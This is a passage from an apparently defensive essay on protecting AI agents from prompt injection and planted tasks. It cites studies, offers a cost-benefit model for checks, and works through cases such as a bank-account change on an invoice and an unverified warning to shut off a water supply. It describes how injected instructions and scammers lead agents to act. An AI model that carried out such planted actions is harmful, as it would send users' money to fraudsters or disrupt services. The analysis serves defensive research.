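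Agents can still ask for missing details. For most models, asking made little difference when the attack was still in a tool result, so the main danger is what the agent accepts in reply. In *ASPI*, 26% of the missing details were dates or times. An agent that asked for a date could accept a date and ignore the rest of the reply. This would help less with a missing recipient, because an attacker could supply a false one.

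Asking for permission also differs from asking for a missing detail. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 often asked before acting, so the injected action did not go ahead. The paper suggests that training models to seek confirmation for sensitive operations may be an effective defence. For this to work, the user needs to see the actual action, including the recipient and the amount, because the agent's own description may repeat the attacker's story. Hossen's agents did this when they advised users to approve the access.

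### How much should ease count?

An action's apparent ease matters little when its source and authorisation are clear. When they are uncertain, ease could be a reason to verify them through a channel the attacker doesn't control, such as a phone number from the company's own records rather than one in the suspicious email. In *SEA*, agents checked fewer than a third of the claims they could have checked, and the scammer's accomplices sometimes answered, so an agent has to both check and choose the channel carefully.

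A simple calculation shows when a check is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that a task is planted, H the harm if the agent carries it out, d the share of planted tasks that the check catches, and v the cost of checking. If the check never rejects an honest task, checking is better than acting at once when

p × d × H > v.

In the earlier invented example, 100 of 10,000 tasks are planted. An honest task brings a benefit of 1, and a planted one does harm of 50. The table compares refusing every clear task with checking every clear task, assuming that each check reduces the net benefit by 0.5 and catches 90% of planted tasks.

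| Planted tasks that are clear | Net gain from refusing clear tasks | Net gain from checking clear tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +1,530 | +2,520 |
| 60% | +30 | +1,185 |
| 30% | −1,470 | −150 |

Checking does better in every row because honest people still get their work done. It also loses much less once attackers learn to write less clearly. A check would have less of an advantage if it wrongly rejected many honest tasks or took days.

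As with refusing, a task's clarity matters only for a middle range of harms. If 90% of planted tasks are clear, the agent should check a clear task when the harm would exceed about 19, and an unclear task when it would exceed about 386.

The harm, H, is greater when the agent can't undo a mistake. If it can, the harm may be no more than the work of undoing it, and the agent can sometimes act first and check afterwards. Money sent to a fraudster may be gone for good, so the agent has to check before paying.

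An agent can also check whether an easier method skips a safeguard or just tedious work. A script that converts 160 temperatures at once just saves tedious work, which is no reason for suspicion. A faster payment route that bypasses the finance department's approval removes a safeguard, so the agent should ask the principal before using it, even if the route is well documented.

### A bug fix, a payment and a warning of disaster

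Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, and a comment in the project's discussion pages suggests changing one line. The comment only suggests how to do what the user already asked for. The agent can read the line, change it in a separate copy of the code and run the tests. Tests can miss malicious code, so somebody should still review the change before it goes live. But the agent doesn't need to distrust the suggestion just because it is short, since many real bugs have one-line fixes.

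An agent needs a different check when the easy fix is to install an unfamiliar package, which could take over the machine. If the agent installed only packages it strictly needed, it would reject almost all of them, because it could usually write the code itself. A more practical rule would let the agent use packages the developer has already approved and try others only on an isolated machine with no passwords.

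Suppose a user asks an agent to sort out the supplier invoices, and one has the correct amount and order number but a new bank account. The user has asked for payments in general, but not to this account. The agent should therefore hold the payment, call the supplier on the number already on file, and get the user's approval for the change. Software should check the account as well as the supplier's name, because this invoice would pass a check on the name alone.

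Real suppliers change banks, so an agent that refused all such invoices would eventually reject a legitimate one. A day's delay usually does far less harm than a payment that nobody can recover. The agent should make the same call if the invoice is untidy, since an unexpected change of account is a much better reason for concern than neat formatting.

The hardest case is an unsolicited chance to prevent a disaster. Suppose an agent handles maintenance messages for a water company and has access to its control system. A stranger writes that someone has contaminated the supply, and gives clear steps for shutting it off within ten minutes. The three-part check blocks the shutdown because the request comes from outside and the company hasn't authorised the agent to act on it. But if the warning is true, people could die because of the delay.

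Cutting off a town's water could endanger people, including hospital patients. A simple comparison of benefit and harm might still favour doing it, because preventing mass poisoning would do so much good, but the writer of the warning can easily describe a worse disaster. If the agent were known to act on such warnings, anyone could shut off the water by sending one, so the share of false warnings would probably rise.

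The agent can raise the alarm without shutting off the water. It should immediately contact the control room through the company's own emergency line, pass on the message as unverified, and check sensor readings that the writer can't alter. The company can also decide in advance which readings authorise the agent to shut off the water. If nobody answers and the readings don't meet that standard, the agent should leave the water on. That would be the wrong decision if the warning were true, so the company needs someone on call who can respond within minutes.
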